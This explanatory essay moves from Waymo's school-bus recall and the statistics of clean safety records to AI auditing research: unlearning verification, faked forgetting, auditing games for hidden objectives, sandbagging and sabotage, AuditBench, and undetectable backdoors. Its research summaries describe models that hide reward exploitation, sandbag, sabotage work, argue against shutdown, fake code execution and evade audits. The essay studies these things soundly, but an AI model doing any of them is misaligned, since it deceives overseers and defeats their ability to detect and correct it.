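Waymo said the November update made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, its safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the filing gives no figures. Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority involving human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of stopped school buses each group encountered.

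Waymo also told an Austin television station that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks, in a statement that the safety researcher Phil Koopman quotes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. That figure is relevant to how dangerous the cars are overall, but it doesn't measure how often they pass stopped school buses or whether the hotfix worked.

Waymo reported that none of the school bus incidents involved a collision and that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working throughout. This is somewhat reassuring, but two dozen violations are too few to establish that passing stopped school buses is safe.

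### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that after a fix, Waymo's cars meet *n* stopped school buses and pass none of them illegally. If the probability of a violation is *p* each time, and the encounters are independent and comparable, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

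If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the cars would have committed at least one violation with a probability of more than 95%.

In an invented example, a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day. After 10,000 encounters without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about one violation every three days. Ruling out more than one violation per 180-day school year would require 540,000 encounters without a violation, or three school years of driving.

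The absence of collisions in Austin's first 24 violations also proves little, because by the same rule it is compatible with a collision in as many as one violation in eight.

Waymo would be unlikely to keep its software unchanged for three years. Strictly, the count starts again with every release, because the earlier encounters tested a different system. Waymo could argue that older encounters still count if an update has nothing to do with school buses, but the trouble with buses was a side effect of the August 2025 release, which changed how cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A clean record from before that release would have given false reassurance about the new software.

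New conditions weaken the bound too. Encounters in one city may be weak evidence about another where buses have different lights, as may encounters in daylight about dark winter mornings. Waymo told the Austin station that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, which should help it test more of these cases. The encounters may also not be independent. If one car meets the same bus at the same stop on 100 mornings, that is much weaker evidence than encounters at 100 different stops.

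The bound also assumes that someone would notice every violation. If monitoring catches only half of them, the true rate could be as high as about 6/*n* after *n* encounters with no recorded violation. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents around its buses, but that is reassuring only if the district could reliably detect them.

### The investigation in November 2026

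Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and received no citations. Bot Mutiny quotes this statement in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) but could not verify it.

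Even if the statement is true, calculating a failure rate from it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars have met since March. Several of those months were summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it. Starting the count just after a known failure also makes the record look cleaner than it is, unless Waymo made a change then that would explain the improvement. An update record with the date and content of that change would make the claim much stronger.

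On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the hotfix, whereas most of those in Austin's public count to mid-January happened before. NHTSA must therefore know of incidents that are not in Austin's count, perhaps from the records it demanded from Waymo, but it is keeping the total confidential.

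NHTSA has confirmed that the cars kept passing stopped school buses after the hotfix. The hotfix may still have helped, because the later incidents occurred over almost a year, while the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. NHTSA will investigate the causes of the later incidents and could demand another recall.

Waymo has since issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one is for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that failed to stay stopped when police used hand signals. The second fault resembles the one at school buses, since in both cases the cars moved off when they should have waited, but the two may not have the same cause.

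*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo filed the freeway recall after its cars entered closed lanes 11 times, and that it had no final fix when it filed. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. It had also restricted freeway driving after a similar recall over construction zones, filed in July as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

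A restriction like this gives much stronger grounds than a software update for saying that a failure has been ruled out. A car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, and location records can show whether it stayed off freeways. Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a similar restriction in November 2025. It wanted the company to stop operating near schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo declined.

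## Deleted records and planted behaviours: tests where the truth is known

Austin's bus cameras recorded what Waymo's cars did, so the school district could tell when the fix had failed. An auditor can't directly observe whether a model retains a deleted record or has a hidden aim. If the auditor tests for either fault and finds nothing, the model may be sound, or the test may be unable to detect the fault.

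Researchers can test an auditing method on models whose true state they know. They build some models with a particular fault and some without it, hide from the auditor which is which, and count the auditor's mistakes. They need both kinds of model to measure both missed faults and false alarms. If every model had the fault, an auditor could get a perfect score by calling them all faulty.

### Comparing a model with one retrained without the records

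Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into exact and approximate ones. Exact unlearning usually means retraining without the data. Approximate methods adjust the existing model, which takes much less computation but leaves it uncertain whether the model has forgotten the data. A model can pass one test of forgetting and fail another, so a company could report only the test its model passed.

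A common test is membership inference, which looks for signs that a record was in the training data. The usual sign is a low loss, which means the model gives the text a high probability. The tester calculates how often the test ranks a random deleted record as more likely to have been in the training data than a random record the model never trained on. A result of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish deleted records from unseen ones, and testers often take this as proof that the model has forgotten the deleted records.

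Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested that assumption. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records, either research paper abstracts or book extracts. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting model without 200 of the records. Because the retrained model had not been fine-tuned on those 200, a valid test should give it a score of about 0.5. They accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

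Both retrained models scored 0.47 on the abstracts. On the books, Llama scored 0.12 and Qwen 0.26, so the test would have wrongly indicated that a company had kept records it had left out. The comparison books came from a different population than the deleted ones, and the test was probably detecting that difference. When Gulati and Wunder used unseen books from the same source as the deleted ones, Qwen's score rose to 0.52. They made this change after seeing the first result and did not try it on Llama, so the evidence for this explanation comes only from Qwen.

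A score near 0.5 is not enough either, because a badly damaged model may treat all records alike. Gulati and Wunder therefore also measured how far an approximate method moved the model towards the retrained one:

shift = (loss after unlearning − loss before) / (loss after retraining − loss before)

Suppose the average loss on the deleted records is 2.0 before unlearning and 2.5 after retraining. An approximate method that raises the loss to 2.3 has a shift of 0.6, because it produces 0.3 of the 0.5 increase. To pass, a method needed a shift of at least 0.5 on the deleted records and within 0.2 of zero on the retained ones. It also could not raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 10% on retained or held-out text.

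They tried three families of approximate methods on Llama and the abstracts, with three training runs for each setting. No setting passed. One family trains the model to do worse on the deleted records and better on the retained ones. At four of the seven strengths tested, the average membership score was close to 0.5, which on its own would suggest that the model had forgotten the deleted records. But perplexity on the retained records had risen between 13-fold and 49 million-fold, so the model was badly damaged.

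Regulators may also want to know which individual records a company removed. An auditor who has copies of the model from before and after the deletion can rank the records by how much their loss changed, and in these experiments the ranking was almost perfect. But if deletions were rare, many of the records flagged this way would not have been deleted. If a detector catches 99% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and one record is deleted for every 100 kept, about half of its flags are wrong. Gulati and Wunder project that, at that ratio, between 37% and 79% of the flags from their two best detectors would be correct.

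These results cover two small models, a small set of added weights and three runs per setting. A stronger attack might still extract the records even when the score is near 0.5. The most important limit for the earlier legal cases is that Gulati and Wunder removed only records they had added themselves in fine-tuning. The test doesn't cover text that a model absorbed in its main training, such as the lyrics in GEMA's case. A copy of GPT-4o retrained without the nine songs would be a good reference for such a test, but only OpenAI could make one.

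### Outputs that imitate forgetting

Gulati and Wunder's methods were genuine attempts to unlearn. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) used image classifiers to study what a dishonest provider could do.

For requests to forget a whole category, such as every picture of one person, the researchers changed only the model's last layer so that it gave confused answers about that category. For requests to forget individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and added a gate that responded to those pictures with the model's answer to a similar picture outside its training data. The first trick passed three kinds of output-based test in 97.0% of cases and the second in 97.7%, although the model's internal representation of the pictures had not changed.

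The gate is an output filter, so like ChatGPT's blocklist of names, it supports only a claim about what users receive. But its answers look ordinary, so testing the outputs it controls can't show that the model still retains the picture.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the activations of the old and new models instead. Their method checks whether the activations changed more for the forgotten pictures than for similar retained ones. It accepted 98.9% of the genuine runs that unlearned categories and 94.9% of those that unlearned individual pictures, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

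However, it is poor at detecting incomplete work. When the researchers removed only three quarters of the pictures in a request and retrained the model, it still accepted the result 84% of the time for categories and 65% of the time for individual pictures. It also counts a run as genuine if the provider carried out a recognised unlearning method, whether or not that method worked. It accepted one of those methods, SCRUB, in about 95% to 99% of cases, but no SCRUB setting passed Gulati and Wunder's tests on Llama. These results don't conflict, because the two papers used different kinds of model, but a regulator should not treat evidence that a company carried out unlearning as evidence that the unlearning was sufficient.

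The auditor also needs both versions of the model and has to trust that the submitted version is the one customers use. Zhou and colleagues do not address that problem, and they have not yet extended the method to models that generate text.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Retraining a model without the deleted records shows the true effect of deleting them. For unwanted behaviour, researchers can plant the behaviour themselves and ask others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 by having four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective.

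The model's objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. It had learned about these flaws from artificial documents describing 52 of them, such as a supposed preference for answers that end by recommending films. Its developers then trained it to exploit the flaws and hide that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which summarises the game, reports that the teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Success depended heavily on having samples of that data, and the one team without them failed. Skill or luck could also explain a single team's failure, but there is similar evidence from *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), which reports that effective audits of language models needed hints about the planted behaviour.

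A method that works on one model can fail on a close copy. In the original game, one technique asked the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, and 1.2% of the results revealed something about the flaws. Another asked it to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, which worked 11.4% of the time. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B with somewhat different training, and both techniques almost never worked on the rebuilt model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

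People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often they succeed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the original game in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea. When many of them worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so both rates may be inflated.

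Agents that use natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, can succeed at such an audit without training data, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread.

### False alarms and missed saboteurs

All four teams in Anthropic's game audited a model with a planted problem, so the game could not measure how often they would wrongly report a problem in a model without one. The UK AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do, and included models that did not sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the auditors.

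The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, while coin tosses would have got an average of 2.5 right.

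Training was much better at removing the problem than at detecting it. A single correct worked example restored the sandbagging models' full performance on the same kind of test. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute adds that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model, and that perfect examples are hard to write for open-ended tasks.

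An auditing game at Anthropic in January 2026 went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly, which guessing would achieve about once in 32 attempts.

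The three sabotaging models had not learned to hide their behaviour, so they were much easier to find than the models in the UK game. Even so, the agent working alone exposed only one of them. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but it left them out of its overall report, and they barely affected average scores across thousands of conversations. A company that publishes only the averages from its audits could therefore miss evidence in its own files.

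### AuditBench

Each of these games involved a handful of models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained them all not to confess.

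The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
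| A second model writes many openings that the target's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last two tools made the agent perform worse. Petri's summaries distracted it from behaviours it would otherwise have found. Models with altered activations often reported faults they didn't have, so reports obtained this way are weak evidence.

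Some agents had the right evidence but did nothing useful with it. One model cheated at programming by writing code that worked only for the known tests. A tool detected features in that model for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target models. Across all the tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned it from documents and had been trained against confessing only by imitating answers that didn't confess. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had also been penalised for confessing. On that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a commercial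 model with an accidental fault.

These rates show how little a clean audit may prove. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that a harmless model always passes. If the audit detects 35.5% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.645) / (0.1 × 0.645 + 0.9) ≈ 6.7%

If it detects 22.2%, the chance is still about 8%. The real situation could be worse, because an agent allowed ten guesses can succeed even if nine are wrong, and every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour to find. More capable agents would probably do better than Haiku 4.5. A company could show this by running its own auditors on AuditBench and publishing their success rate alongside the result of the real audit.

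### Using training to bring out a behaviour

A newer method assumes that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has that behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One left out obvious risks, for example, and another argued against being shut down. Each had a matching control model without the fault. None of ten kinds of prompting attack distinguished the faulty models from the controls.

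The researchers then trained every model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour. When only 5% of the weights could change, the faulty models learned the general behaviour faster than their controls. The difference disappeared when all the weights could change, because the controls learned the behaviour too.

The method also worked on seven AuditBench models, chosen because their behaviour was clear, and on faults that nobody had planted. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code. After training limited to 5% of the adjustable weights, it did so 64% as much as after full training. It showed no angry outbursts and never recommended hard drugs, two behaviours it was not known to have.

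The auditor has to guess what the behaviour is, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Nobody can train a model on examples of every possible fault, so the method suits narrow claims, such as the claim that a model doesn't pretend to have run code. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### What a cryptographic training record can prove

Another approach is to check how a company trained the model instead of testing the finished model. The company can publish a cryptographic commitment to its training data, a short code that different data could not later match. It can then prove, without revealing the data, that it trained the model on that data by the procedure it declared.

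*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves how a model was fine-tuned. The proof covers the public starting model, the choice of examples and each update to the weights. Producing it takes 17 to 31 seconds per training step, so 150 steps would take 42 to 78 minutes if done one after another. Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. The system covers methods that train a small set of added weights, and uses simplified arithmetic to keep the proofs manageable. Proving the whole training of a commercial model would be a far larger task.

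Such a record could help with a deletion request, because a company could use it to prove that it had retrained a model from a given starting point on a given set of data. Someone would still have to check that the data didn't include the deleted record, or copies or paraphrases of it. The starting model might also have learned from the deleted record before the training that the proof covers.

A training record can't prove that the resulting model lacks a behaviour, because training that goes as planned can still produce unintended behaviour. ChatGPT's goblin habit is an example. OpenAI trained the model with the reward it meant to use, so even a perfect record of that training would have contained no irregularity, though it would have helped investigators trace the habit.

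Auditors would benefit from knowing that the training data they receive are the data the company used, since data access seems to have mattered so much in Anthropic's game. But reading the data may not reveal everything. Treutlein and colleagues removed the instructions and private reasoning that mentioned sabotage from their saboteur models' training examples. When asked to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", one of the models still wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic. The researchers think it may have picked up the goal from examples that didn't state it.

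### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael P. Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test, present or future, can detect. A backdoor here is a secret way to alter an input slightly so that a classifier gives the answer its trainer wants.

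The most general result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns auditors who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. A trainer can then add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ, except with negligible probability. An auditor is "efficient" if the computing time it needs doesn't grow explosively with the size of the secret key.

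In a stronger result, auditors can't tell whether a model has a backdoor even when they can see all its weights and training data. This applies only to certain simple kinds of network, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

In one version of the stronger result, the trainer runs the normal procedure on the given data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No inspection of the finished model can rule out this kind of tampering. A cryptographic training record could do so, but only if it also showed that the trainer could not choose those numbers.

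The theorem means that a company can't show that its model has no backdoors just by letting outsiders query it for as long as they like. This isn't evidence that any commercial model has a backdoor. The theorem assumes a trainer who deliberately plants one, and the stronger result has not been proved for large language models. Auditors have a better chance of finding accidental faults, like those in Mythos 5 or Grok, because nobody designed those faults to avoid detection.

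### Where absence can be proved

The theorem limits what efficient auditors can do, but a small enough network allows an exhaustive check. Take a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. It computes

*a* = max(0, *x* − *y*)

*b* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

output = 2*a* + *b*

Suppose the output controls a machine and must never exceed 2.6. Testing can't settle this, since there are infinitely many inputs. But neither *a* nor *b* can be greater than 1, so the output can't exceed 3. That is too loose, and the next step is to split the inputs into two groups:

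| Inputs | Largest possible *a* | Largest possible *b* | Output is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *y* from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| *y* from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The two groups cover every input, so the output never exceeds 2.5. This is a complete proof of an exclusion claim, and anyone can check it.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, used a more sophisticated method to prove safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 units like *a* and *b*. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of units. Each unit can be either at zero or above it, so two units have at most four combinations and 300 have up to about 10⁹⁰. Good methods avoid examining most of these combinations, but they still can't handle the billions of weights in a commercial language model.

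Size is one obstacle. Another is that nobody has a formula for "the model never deceives its user" that is as precise as "the output never exceeds 2.6". Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would not know exactly what to prove.

Proving something about the system around a large model, such as a text filter or Waymo's freeway restriction, is usually easier than proving something about the model itself. Suppose a bank's AI agent can make payments only through a short program that blocks any payment above €1,000. That limit holds whatever the model does, even if it contains an undetectable backdoor. The agent could still send €1,000 a hundred times, so the bank would also need a cap on the daily total.

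The misconfiguration in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed that someone has to check the real connections, not just the design. A working barrier to the internet would have prevented the attacks on outside systems without anyone having to predict what Mythos 5 would do.

### Why later training calls for new tests

Like Waymo's driving record, test results and proofs about a model apply only to the version the auditor examined. Gulati and Wunder measured the effect of a routine update by training their models on 200 new records without deleting anything. On the scale where 0 is the original fine-tuned model and 1 is the retrained one, the results for the 200 records at issue were:

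| Model | Abstracts | Books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same data, trained again with different random choices | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Original model after a routine update | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model after the same update | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The update made the original model appear to have forgotten a little, and it also changed the retrained model's result. An auditor who compared an updated model with an old reference would confuse the effects of the deletion with those of the update. The auditor can avoid this by giving the reference model the same update and repeating the comparison.

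Deleted information can also come back. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that it may survive in a search index, a cache or an agent's memory after the company has changed the model. They treat suppressing an answer, deleting a record and stopping the record from influencing later actions as separate outcomes that each need their own evidence. They also want that evidence to cover a stated period, including the updates made during it.

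Kane and colleagues found that a little training made a planted fault appear generally, when it had previously appeared only under one kind of system prompt. They deliberately used blatant examples, but a business that fine-tunes a model on its own records might include similar examples without noticing. The developer's clean audit of the original model would not cover the business's version.

After an update, a company therefore has to repeat its deletion tests and its search for hidden behaviours on the new weights. It also has to redo any formal proof about the network and add the update to its training record. The bank's payment cap needs another check only if someone has changed the program that enforces it or given the agent another way to send money.
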